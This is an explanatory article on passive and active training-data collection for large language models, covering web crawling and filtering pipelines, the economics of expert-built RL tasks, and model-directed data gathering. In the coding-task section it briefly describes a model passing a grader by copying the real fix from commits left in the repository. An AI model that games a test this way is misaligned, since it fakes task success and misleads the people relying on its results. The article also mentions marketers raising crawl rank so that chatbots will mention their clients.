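# Passive and active data collection for training large models, and whether building datasets by hand can scale

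## How large models get their training data

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes them slightly with each example until its predictions fit real text. The content of those examples therefore strongly affects what the model can do. For years, developers relied mostly on passive collection, which means taking text from the web largely as they found it. They now also use active collection, which means looking for data, or paying people to write it, because a model is bad at a particular task.

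A model's training corpus is all the material it trains on. Developers count text in tokens, each of which is a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) cut a web archive down to 36.5 trillion bytes of text, or about 8 trillion tokens, which is about four and a half bytes per token. An English letter takes up one byte, so a typical token covers four or five characters. The ratio depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model with a corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens, compares tokenizers by how many bytes each token covers. Tokenizers differ on this measure, so two developers' token counts are only roughly comparable.

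The companies with the strongest models say little about their training data. They publish summaries for the European Union on a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes this form as a "common minimal baseline". It offers three size brackets for text, the largest of which is anything above 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI selected that bracket in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), as did Anthropic in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Neither company breaks the total down by source. For proportions, one has to look at open models. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually well documented because its developers released the data for every stage of training.

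### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts each next token in a passage, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the token that comes next. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, made up 76.1 percent of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6 percent, and GitHub code 6.9 percent. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04 percent.

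Many developers then add a shorter stage, midtraining, which keeps the same next-token method but changes the data. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on an open model from China's Zhongguancun Academy, defines it as "capability-oriented continued pre-training" and reports using about 600 billion tokens for it, after 4.2 trillion tokens of general text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens of better web pages, mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning, much of which other models had written. At this stage, a model's weaknesses begin to influence the choice of data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that Steerling-8B's developers focused its midtraining on mathematics and code because the pretrained model lagged furthest behind on those.

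Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic (2026) says that it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large, diverse datasets for language ability, then post-trained it to be an effective assistant whose behavior fits the values the company has set out. For post-training, developers use prompts instead of documents, and pair each prompt with information that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. In supervised fine-tuning, this is a full answer for the model to imitate, and the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model had about 2.3 million such examples. In preference tuning, it is a pair of answers, one better than the other, and Olmo 3 used 200,000 prompts of that kind. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the pretraining figure.

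Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes last. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each item of RL data is therefore a task and a way to score attempts at it, rather than an answer to imitate. When a task takes many steps, for example in a simulated office or a real code base, developers call the whole setting an RL environment. Olmo 3's RL set held about 105,000 prompts. For mathematics, the grader compares the model's final answer with a reference. For code, it runs tests, and for open-ended chat, another language model gives a score between 0 and 1.

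The model writes the rest of the RL training text itself. Olmo 3's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and in the larger model's RL run, 20 of the 28 machines only generated attempts. A fairly small number of tasks can therefore supply a long training run, which is partly why writing them by hand is conceivable.

### Passive and active collection

Passive collection means gathering data without regard to what the model in training still lacks. A general web crawler, for example, fetches the same pages whether the model is good or bad at chemistry. Active collection means seeking or creating new data because it should teach the current model something. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) gave the term this meaning in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*. They argued that AI research had concentrated on how models learn from data and neglected the question of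 which data to collect, and they proposed a formal criterion for what is worth collecting. Their running example is a virtual assistant that chats with people and runs errands for them on websites. If it is trained only once, on a fixed set of conversations, it falls behind as products, news and language change.

Filtering differs from active collection because even a sophisticated filter can only select from documents already in the archive. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion after filtering and removing duplicates.

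Prioritised training, which means choosing what to train on from an existing pool, also adds no new data. Before RL on the smaller Olmo 3 model, the team had the model try each task eight times and removed any task it solved more than 62.5 percent of the time, meaning in six or more attempts. For the larger model, the team used what it calls "active sampling", which fills each training batch with tasks on which the model's attempts earned different scores. The training method works by comparing those scores, so a task on which every attempt scores the same is no use to it. Despite its name, active sampling is a form of prioritised training, because it makes better use of existing tasks but cannot add new ones. Jiang and colleagues note that such methods change the order and frequency in which a model sees its data, but not the range of that data. If a corpus contains no song lyrics, for example,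 no way of sampling from it will produce any.

Classical active learning comes closer to active collection, though their similar names make the two easy to confuse. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 unlabelled scans and can afford to have radiologists read a thousand. Instead of choosing the thousand at random, it can train a model on the first few readings, ask the radiologists to read the scans the model is least certain about, retrain and repeat. The hospital already has the scans and is paying only for labels. *A Survey on Active Deep Learning* (2021) splits such systems into a selector, which picks the samples, and a predictor, which learns from them.

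Active learning also has a known problem that may matter for active collection. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) points out that the choice of items depends on the model used to select them, while datasets tend to outlast models because they are expensive. In the paper's experiment, a neural network trained on data selected by a different kind of model did worse than the same network trained on randomly drawn data. Data collected to address a current model's failings could likewise be less useful for later models, though the experiment did not test this.

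Other researchers use "active" and "passive" differently. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (2022) counts active learning as a form of active data collection. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), an agent is "active" if it gathers its own experience and "passive" if it trains on experience another agent gathered, regardless of what either agent needed to learn.

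### Manual and automatic

Whether data collection is passive or active is independent of whether it is manual or automatic, though it is easy to equate passive with automatic and active with manual because crawlers are software and experts are people. Collection is passive or active depending on why someone gathers the data, and manual or automatic depending on whether people or software decide what goes in, item by item or topic by topic.

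| | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | Annotators label a fixed dataset by hand | A general crawler follows links across the web |
| **Active** | Engineers notice that an assistant is weak on song lyrics and send a crawler for them | A model finds its own weakness and searches for data to mend it |

Passive data can take a lot of skilled labor to produce. One source for Olmo 3's RL tasks is a set of college-level exam questions and answers. Subject experts wrote them to test students, not to address any model's shortcomings.

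In the song-lyrics case, from Jiang and colleagues, a crawler fetches the data just as it does in a general crawl, but someone looked at the model first. Olmo 3's midtraining offers a real counterpart. For each skill they wanted to improve, the developers collected or generated candidate datasets and tested each in a short training run, typically on a few billion tokens of the new data mixed with ordinary web text. They kept the datasets that raised the scores. One candidate was a fresh crawl that started from hand-made lists of scientific, educational and general websites. Compared with web text alone, it added about two points each on science questions, non-science questions and mathematics. This was people-directed active collection, though not a pure case, because choosing "high value" sites depends at least as much on general good judgment as on any diagnosis of the model.

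When a model takes over deciding what data to collect, it can get that data in several ways. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes selecting material from existing sources, acting in an environment and recording the results, and writing new data. It also treats acquiring data and selecting from it as separate steps, much as Jiang and colleagues do. Using synthetic data, which is data written by a model, does not by itself make collection active. A system that writes textbook pages on every subject without checking what the student model already knows is automatic but passive.

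Building a dataset commonly combines human choices with automated work. OpenAI, for example, says it uses specialized models to write data for domains, languages, tasks and formats where training data is comparatively scarce. People presumably chose many of those targets.

### Offline and online

Developers can collect training data offline or online. Offline collection is separate from the model's use and includes crawling the web, buying data and commissioning experts to produce it. Online collection gathers data from people's use of the model. For example, developers can train a virtual assistant on logs of which answers people found useful and which errands failed.

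The summaries from Anthropic and OpenAI both describe online collection. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions when users have allowed it or have sent feedback, and on data from its employees' use of internal model versions. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on people's interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, but not on interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself. So data from "the model's own use" often comes from the use of its predecessors.

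Online collection can be passive or active too. A developer who keeps every log gets events in their natural proportions. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that in such records from robots, routine situations often dominate. Active collection targets the informative moments. Jiang and colleagues propose that the assistant's developers build a dataset from the sessions that went badly. This is close to filtering, since the sessions are already in a log, but they are new to the training data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says whether it singles out failures this way.

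Choosing which data to collect can make a large difference. *RECALL* (2026) started with a robot-control model that succeeded in 59.8 percent of its attempts. Extra demonstrations from the usual starting positions brought its success rate to 60.2 percent, while the same amount from situations where the model was highly uncertain brought it to 72.4 percent. Robot demonstrations take time to collect and most are alike, so this result does not show whether active collection would help as much with trillions of tokens of web text.

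All developers of frontier models use more than one source of training data. GPT-6 Astra's corpus includes Common Crawl, data from OpenAI's own crawler, user conversations, synthetic data, and examples of office work that experienced professionals created for training. The debate is over whether the next gains will come from gathering more published material and filtering it better, paying experts to write what models need, or letting the model direct data collection. The answer depends on how much published text is left, what hand-built data costs as the volume grows, whether training on it improves a model at tasks the data doesn't include, and whether model-directed collection works at the scale of a large model.

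## The case for collecting what people publish and filtering it

Most pretraining text is material that people published for others to read. Developers copy it in bulk and discard most of it. Both the strengths and the gaps of passive collection come from how developers copy and filter this text.

### How a crawler chooses pages

A web crawler keeps a database of addresses, downloads some of the pages, and adds the links it finds to the database. Common Crawl, the nonprofit whose archive supplied most of Olmo 3's pretraining text, crawls the web this way about once a month. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites). About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive.

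The crawler has addresses for more pages than it can fetch, so it needs a way to rank them. Common Crawl relies mainly on harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to all the others in the web's network of links. The harmonic centrality of site x is the sum, over every other site y, of the reciprocal of the number of links on the shortest path from y to x: H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x). A site that links directly to x adds 1, a site two links away adds a half, and a site with no path to x adds nothing. Common Crawl (2017) listed resistance to spam among the measure's advantages. Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel explained on the project's mailing list that a domain's centrality rank determines how many of its addresses go into the sample that starts a crawl (reply to Allison, *URL seeds?*, 2024).

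The collection is passive because nothing in this calculation refers to a language model. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) recounts that Common Crawl's founder set it up in 2007 to give small companies and researchers the kind of web data that only big search engines had. AI training was never its mission, and its staff stress that the archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample.

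The ranking also does little to find the pages that developers later want. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) compared how fully Common Crawl had fetched each of 5.7 million hosts with the share of each host's fetched pages that passed a quality filter, and found almost no correlation (−0.08). If the unfetched pages resemble the fetched ones from the same hosts, that single crawl skipped about 58 million pages that would have passed the filter, even though it already had their addresses. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) points out that filtering can't recover skipped pages. Some researchers have therefore proposed crawlers guided by quality scores. Marketers have noticed that rank affects how often a site gets crawled, and *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) describes how they try to raise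 a client's rank so that chatbots will mention the client.

### From web page to training text

Two developers published detailed accounts of their filtering in 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* starts from the company's own crawl of about 1.2 trillion pages, supplemented by Common Crawl. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* starts from 245 billion pages drawn from Common Crawl and outside suppliers.

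A downloaded page is HTML that mixes the article with menus, advertisements and scripts, so the first step is to extract the text. Standard extraction programs often lose equations and computer code, which developers particularly want, so Reflection wrote its own parser. For scientific pages, Microsoft has a language model mark each section of the text "keep" or "remove", without being able to add any words. For Wikipedia, Microsoft got better results from the raw markup than from cleaned-up text, although the markup is about three times as long.

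Next, a small classifier identifies the language of each page so that each language can have suitable filters. Removing duplicates takes out far more text. Exact copies are easy to find because software can reduce each page to a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts. For near-copies, developers commonly use MinHash, which breaks pages into short overlapping pieces and uses a sample of hashes to estimate how many pieces two pages share. Microsoft had 794 billion pages left after removing adult sites, blocklisted domains and other unwanted material. Removing exact duplicates reduced that to 423 billion, and removing near-duplicates reduced it to 190 billion, so about three quarters of the pages were redundant.

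Rule-based filters then discard pages that are too short, have odd word lengths or punctuation, or repeat the same phrases. These rules suit ordinary prose, but when Reflection tested a standard set on the technical web pages in its finished corpus, it found that the rules would have deleted 80 to 88 percent of the text. The company avoided this by sorting pages into mathematics, code, science and general English, then looking for separate rules for each.

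To compare possible filtering rules, Reflection had a language model grade a sample of pages from 0 to 4. Reflection then scored each rule by dividing the rise in the average grade by the fraction of text the rule removed. For example, a rule that deletes a fifth of the text and raises the average from 1.5 to 1.7 scores 0.2/0.2, or 1. Deleting pages at random scores zero on average. Before adopting any rule, staff also read samples of what the highest-scoring rules would delete.

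The last filter is a learned quality classifier. Running a large language model on every page would cost too much, so Reflection used one to label several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not. It then trained a much smaller model on those labels and used that model to score the rest. The table shows how much text remained after each step, excluding the non-English pages that Reflection processed separately.

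| Step completed | Tokens left (trillions) | Share of previous step | Share of starting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates removed | 111.0 | – | 100% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 52.7 | 47% | 47% |
| Rule-based filters | 19.5 | 37% | 18% |
| Quality classifier | 9.7 | 50% | 9% |

The share kept varied widely by subject. About 35 percent of the mathematics survived filtering, compared with 7 percent of general English. Microsoft kept 4.6 billion general web pages out of 73.4 billion English ones, or about 6 percent, while Olmo 3 kept 4 percent. However, Microsoft also took science and code pages from the same crawl through separate pipelines.

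### Why developers keep crawling

Even after so much is discarded, the remaining text is very cheap. Developers must pay for computing and engineers' salaries, but they don't have to pay anyone to write the text. Common Crawl gives its archive away, and for most of its history only a handful of people ran it. Filtering also requires little human labeling. To select programming pages, Microsoft used about 2,000 human labels to tune the instructions for a language-model judge, and ended up with 233 billion tokens, or about 117 million per label.

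The breadth of crawled data is useful but hard to price. A developer who commissions data has to know which skills to ask for, while a crawl brings in chess commentary, repair manuals and arguments about tax law without anyone requesting them. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* calls diverse sources "technically important to support generalization across domains".

An experiment on an earlier generation of Microsoft's models lends this some support. The team trained two large models on about 20 trillion tokens each, changing only the proportions of the sources. One mix had extra science, and the other was about half code. In small trial runs, the science-heavy mix did better at predicting held-out scientific text. It also led early in the large runs, but the code-heavy mix overtook it midway through training and finished ahead on science.

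The team suspects the cause is two sources of good but repetitive scientific text, which made up 11.8 percent of the science-heavy mix and 0.3 percent of the other. Such text may help a small model but add little for a large one. This is only a hypothesis, because the mixes also differed in other ways. If it is right, variety matters more as models grow, and trials on small models will tend to underestimate its value.

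Better filters can also get more out of the same crawl. Reflection tested this by changing only the quality classifier, comparing its own with the widely used one from DCLM, an open project on training data. Each classifier sorted the same English web corpus into quality tiers. Reflection then trained models of increasing size on each version, with the same number of tokens and the same schedule for repeating the better pages.

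Reflection converted the result into computing power by fitting a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the baseline models, which used DCLM's classifier. C is the training compute, L is the error in predicting held-out text, and c is the error that would remain however much compute was added. The exponent b is negative, so error falls as compute rises. Reflection used the curve to calculate how much compute the baseline would need to match each new model. Averaged over model sizes, the baseline would need 35 percent more compute than the new models to predict general web text equally well. Reflection treats differences below 5 percent as noise.

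This is a substantial gain from changing one filter, but the test used Reflection's own validation text and measured how well the model predicted it rather than how well the model performed tasks. Reflection's classifier also matched the company's quality labels better than DCLM's did, scoring 0.949 against 0.595 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. That comparison is weaker evidence because Reflection trained its classifier on labels from the same judge.

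*CuraWeb* (2026) found that a pipeline combining rules with model-based filtering kept about twice as much high-quality text as rules alone, and that models trained on the two versions performed about equally well. A better filter can therefore increase the amount of usable text as well as its quality.

How strictly to filter depends on the size of the model. Reflection divided its English text into twenty quality tiers and found that the smallest models did best when trained on the top three, while the largest model in the test did best with the top six. The company kept the top nine for its final model, which was to train for much longer. Developers who tune a filter on small models may throw away text that a larger model could use.

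A more basic weakness of quality classifiers is that they partly measure style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles and ran them through the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, another widely used open corpus. About 7 percent of the documents went from rejected to accepted. Language can distort scores even more. Ostendorff found that DCLM's classifier, which was trained on English, gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005. Such scores are useful to the extent that models trained on the selected pages turn out better, but they are not a general measure of how good a page is.

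### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't repeat these tests on the corpora of most leading models, and other developers besides OpenAI and Anthropic also say little about theirs. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, found "almost nothing of interest" in its training data documentation. The main points were that the data came from the open internet, public repositories and third parties, and that some of it might be subject to intellectual property rights.

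Microsoft announced that it had trained MAI-Thinking-1 on "clean and commercially licensed data". Willison then read the technical report and found that most of the web text came from a crawl of the public web. The report is still much more informative than most, with page counts for nearly every filtering step, but it omits the full list of datasets and suppliers for "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons". Reflection doesn't name its suppliers of web pages either.

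### What published text leaves out

People mostly publish finished work. A journal article presents the successful proof without the failed attempts that preceded it. Software is a partial exception, because programmers on GitHub publish their changes along with the final code. Microsoft's corpus has 1.26 trillion tokens of code files, 4.5 trillion of commits (saved changes to code), and 1.19 trillion of pull requests (proposed changes and the discussion around them). For commits, the model is given the files as they were before the change and learns to predict the edit. Even so, a commit records a change that someone decided to keep, and rarely the failed attempts before it.

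Cleaning can remove some of the steps that people do publish. Analysts often work in notebooks, which mix code, results and comments. Reflection keeps many notebooks but deletes the results, so the training data shows what an analyst tried but not what happened. Microsoft says that pretraining and midtraining give its model broad knowledge without specifying how to solve long tasks, which it leaves to reinforcement learning.

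Some knowledge never reaches a public page. An experienced insurance adjuster may sense that a claim is wrong without being able to say why, and the company's records of past claims are private. Microsoft says it didn't pretrain on private customer data except where users had opted in or an agreement covered it. Public text also covers some subjects less than others. Microsoft went through its 0.3 trillion tokens of mathematics more than five times on average, but used only about half of its general web text. Crawling more ordinary pages would do little to fix the shortage of mathematics.

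A corpus also stops at the date of its last snapshot. Microsoft announced its model in June 2026, but the web pages in its corpus ended in September 2025 and the GitHub code in June 2025. An extreme case is talkie, a model pretrained only on English text from before 1931. When Willison asked it for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a file format for web images, it replied that someone had produced one in 1860.

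## The case for paying experts to build training tasks

Published text contains little of the trial and error behind a long piece of work. A developer can instead give the model long tasks and let it go through the trial and error itself, but someone has to build the tasks and a way to score them. Building them is manual dataset engineering, and it is also active collection because the builders look for tasks that current models do badly.

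### What the builders make

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. They define an RL environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what each action does, such as a file system or a simulated application. Each task adds an instruction and a grader to the environment.

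A coding task can start from a bug that programmers have already fixed. The builder copies the project's repository, meaning its code and history of changes, from the commit just before the fix, when the tests that check for the bug still fail. The environment is usually a container, an isolated software system that holds the code and the tools for editing and running it. The instruction describes the fault, and the model reads files, edits the code and tries it out until it stops. The grader then runs the tests, and the attempt passes if the tests that failed at the start now succeed and the others still do. Even with this simple design, the builder can make mistakes, such as leaving later commits in the repository, which lets the model look up the real fix and copy it.

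For an office task, the builder might first write a working imitation of Excel. The model is given raw sales data and told to make a pivot table, a kind of summary table, showing revenue by region. The grader compares the result with the builder's reference solution. Imitating an application takes far more work than copying a repository, but one imitation can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one.

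AI companies outsource much of this work because copying websites is slow, rote programming, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Investors are also funding more ambitious imitations. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a startup that simulates whole workplaces for AI agents.

### Why a task needs both successes and failures

A well-built task can still teach a model nothing because of how developers turn scores into training. They commonly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each attempt in a group at the same task, the software calculates an advantage, A = (R − μ)/σ, where R is the attempt's score, μ is the group's average score and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's scores differ. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and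 those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose that the group has 64 attempts and that a pass scores 1 and a failure 0.

| Passes out of 64 | σ | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | 0.12 | +7.9 | −0.13 |
| 32 | 0.50 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 63 | 0.12 | +0.13 | −7.9 |
| 64 | 0 | no signal | – |

When all 64 attempts pass or all 64 fail, every score equals the average, so the training software has no attempt to favor. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with pass-or-fail scores, their standard deviation, σ, also sets the strength of the update. If k attempts out of 64 pass, σ = √(k(64 − k))/64. By this measure, the update is about four times as strong when half the attempts pass as when only one does.

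Hard tasks therefore need large groups. If the model passes a task with probability p, a group of G attempts will all pass or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task with a 2 percent pass rate, that probability is 85 percent with 8 attempts and 27 percent with 64. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had attempted 64 times each. The model never solved 4.0 percent of them and always solved 7.2 percent. Groups of 8 would give no signal on 44 percent of the problems, and groups of 64 would give none on 17 percent.

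Developers can discard the useless groups and sample more, as *DAPO* (2025) proposed, but the discarded attempts still use compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a model needs 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average to produce at least one pass and one failure, where p is the pass rate. That is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50 percent and about 50 at 2 percent. Some other training methods are less wasteful. The self-distillation method in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) has the model learn from its own successful attempts, so it can use all-pass groups but not all-fail groups.

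Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. Pass rates depend on the model as well as the task, so builders need access to a strong current model to tell whether a task is useful, and tasks become less useful as models improve.

### The argument that cheap tasks waste compute

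Mechanize builds RL environments and sells them to leading AI laboratories, so it has an obvious interest in persuading them to pay more per task. But its argument for paying more is specific enough to check. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu published it on the company's website in August 2025 as *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*.

They began with the length of an attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes much like the coding task above, an attempt took about 20,000 tokens. In their experience, the hardest training tasks of the time already took about 100,000. Epoch AI had observed that lengths were growing fivefold a year, so they expected half a million tokens within a year. For the price, they used the $15 per million output tokens that customers paid for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. With 64 attempts per task, one training run would cost

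500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480 per task.

Laboratories reuse tasks in research runs and again in production. Assuming five uses, each task would consume $2,400 of compute over its life.

Erdil and colleagues then argued that data and compute are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is plentiful. A laboratory that spends $2,400 running a task saves little by paying only $100 for the task itself, and it gets a worse training run. They predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. They also expected spending per task to rise in proportion to compute per task, which would favor full-time experts over low-paid contractors and software that generates tasks by formula. Barber and Denain's interviewees later put the usual price at $200 to $2,000.

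The essay gives no formula for how much a laboratory should pay, but a simple one can be derived. Let c be the compute cost per task and d the price of the task, and suppose that a task's training value grows as d^a, with a between 0 and 1. A laboratory with a fixed budget can afford a number of tasks proportional to 1/(d + c), so it gets the most training value by maximizing d^a/(d + c). The best price is d = c × a/(1 − a), which rises in proportion to the compute cost, as Erdil and colleagues say.

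The right price for a task depends on a, which the essay doesn't estimate. If doubling the price of a task makes it 41 percent more useful (a = 0.5), a laboratory that spends $2,400 on compute per task should also pay $2,400 for the task. If doubling the price makes it 15 percent more useful (a = 0.2), the laboratory should pay $600. If the gain is just under 3 percent (a = 0.04), it should pay about $100. The case for expensive tasks therefore depends on how much the extra money improves them, and the essay contains no experiment on that.

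### Checking the $2,400

The estimate of compute is also sensitive to its inputs. Erdil and colleagues took the group size of 64 attempts per problem from the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, but the developer's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives 16. The figure of 64 appears in *DeepSeekMath*, an earlier project by the same company, which limited attempts to 1,024 tokens. *ZGCM-1*, the report on the open Chinese model, describes runs with 8 or 16 attempts per problem, of up to 65,536 new tokens each.

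Here is the same sum with other inputs, keeping the $15 price and five uses:

| Case | Tokens per attempt | Attempts | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's forecast | 500,000 | 64 | $480 | $2,400 |
| Forecast length, DeepSeek-R1's group size | 500,000 | 16 | $120 | $600 |
| Hard tasks in August 2025 | 100,000 | 64 | $96 | $480 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20,000 | 64 | $19 | $96 |
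| Upper limit for ZGCM-1 | 65,536 | 16 | $16 | $79 |

The argument that saving money on tasks is a false economy is strongest for the long tasks that laboratories increasingly want. It mostly doesn't apply to tasks of the length typical of SWE-bench Verified, where a $100 task costs about as much as the compute it uses.

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) provides some support for groups of 64. It compared group sizes from 4 to 128 while holding the total number of attempts fixed, and 64 was mostly the best in one set of tests. Groups of this size are not essential, though, since the method in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* needs only one attempt per task at a time.

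The $15 price is more debatable because laboratories don't pay the public price for their own compute. Sacra, a research firm, put Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense. That expense covers more than serving customers, so on average customers pay at least 1.72 times what it costs to serve them. If the same ratio held for Grok 4, the $2,400 would fall to about $1,400 or less.

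Erdil and colleagues anticipate this objection. They call the public price the true opportunity cost, because the laboratory could have sold the same computing time to customers. This is right if customers are waiting and machines are scarce. Anthropic spent $5 billion on higher-cost short-term compute, which suggests that this sometimes happens. If a laboratory has spare machines or would have to cut prices to sell more, its actual costs are the better measure.

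The sum also prices every token at the rate for text the model writes. Many tokens in an agent's transcript are files and test results that the model only reads, and PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) notes that leading developers charge five or six times as much for writing as for reading. On the other hand, the sum leaves out the computing needed to update the model after the attempts, which could be substantial.

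DeepSeek's accounts of its training allow a rough check without relying on public prices. The RL run for R1-Zero, an experimental version of its model, used 512 graphics processors for about 198 hours. It had 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, so each use of a question took about 0.3 processor-hours, or about $1.50 even at $5 per processor-hour. These were mostly mathematics, coding and logic questions, and none involved the long sessions in simulated software that Erdil and colleagues had in mind. Still, compute per task clearly varies by a factor of hundreds, so no single price can be right for all tasks.

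### Do experts have to write them?

*Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025), published a month before the essay on cheap tasks, argued that low-skill labeling was no longer a source of progress. Workers paid a few dollars an hour could produce the simple examples that early models needed, but newer models have mastered the basics and struggle with long tasks such as managing a large software project.

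Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of an infrastructure engineer, who has to build systems that keep running when a part fails, resist attacks and cope with growth. Only someone who has done the job can set up a realistic test of those skills. The researchers want such people to work full time on an environment for months, because contractors who work on it only occasionally lack the context. They concede that grading also gets harder, since a simple scoring script can't measure whether a model would make an effective lawyer.

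The claim fits the most advanced language models better than it fits the labeling industry as a whole. *Environments and Training Data for RL Gyms*, a December 2026 sales page from the labeling company iMerit, offers expert-written tasks in simulated workplaces. The company still lists tools for annotating images, video, audio and text, and advertises human-checked labels for robotics. A sales page doesn't show how much of each the company sells, but the older work apparently continues.

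Besiroglu and colleagues compare two systems to show how much training data matters. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from text. They state, without giving figures, that AlphaGo Zero used more compute but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, code and translate. They conclude that the main difference was the training data.

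The comparison between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 shows that compute spent on narrow data produces a narrow skill, but it is an awkward argument for hand-built environments. AlphaGo Zero had a purpose-built environment and a flawless grader, since the rules of Go determine who wins. GPT-3 got its breadth largely from passively collected text that people had published for other reasons. Experts who want a similarly broad result from RL would have to build environments for a great many kinds of work, or hope that skills learned in a few carry over to the rest.

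Complementarity implies that a good task is worth a lot to a laboratory with expensive compute, whatever the task cost to make, but not that a person must write it. DeepSeek had a language model write test cases for some of its coding graders, then kept the ones that exposed faults in incorrect programs. In its job advertisement *Software Engineer*, Mechanize expects its own task builders to use coding agents. If models can build whole environments of the same quality as experts can, the same argument supports spending more on models instead of experts.

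A laboratory can also limit the waste by screening cheap tasks before training on them. On Mechanize's figures, eight trial attempts cost $60. If a laboratory buys tasks at $100, screens them all and discards three out of four, each remaining task has cost $640, still well below a few thousand dollars. But eight attempts will wrongly reject most tasks with a 2 percent pass rate, which may be among the most valuable. The laboratory also can't tell from a pass rate whether the grader is right. A spreadsheet task whose reference solution has the wrong regional totals could still produce a healthy mix of passes and failures, and someone who knows the work would have to open the file to find the error.

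## The case for letting the model direct its own data collection

Before an expert can build a training task, someone has to decide what the task should be about. People usually decide by looking at what a model does badly and guessing which new data would help. Jiang and colleagues argue that a system could make this choice itself, searching for useful data much as training software searches for good parameter values. They start by claiming that the two usual sources of training data, datasets and simulators, are less different than they look.

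### Why a simulator is like a fixed dataset

A language model learns from text that people have already written. An RL agent, a program that learns by acting and receiving scores, produces its own data. This seems to let it discover things that nobody gave it, although it usually acts in a simulator whose designers have already decided which situations can arise, which actions are possible and what each action leads to.

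A shopping assistant trained on a simulated web can find odd routes through the simulated shops, and exploration methods can push it toward pages it has rarely visited. But it will never encounter a kind of checkout page that the designers left out. Exploring a simulator therefore amounts to sampling from a dataset that already exists, even though nobody has written it down.

Adding settings to a simulator widens the range of experience an agent can collect, but the agent is still limited to what the simulator can produce. NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use to train agents, can vary its layout and rules from one game to the next, yet playing it gives an agent no practice at tasks outside the game, such as booking a flight.

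Jiang and colleagues suspected that agents were in a worse position than language models, which had improved fairly predictably with larger text corpora. The researchers knew of no similar trend for agents facing new tasks. A simulator also goes out of date, as a fixed corpus does.

### Two loops and a virtual assistant

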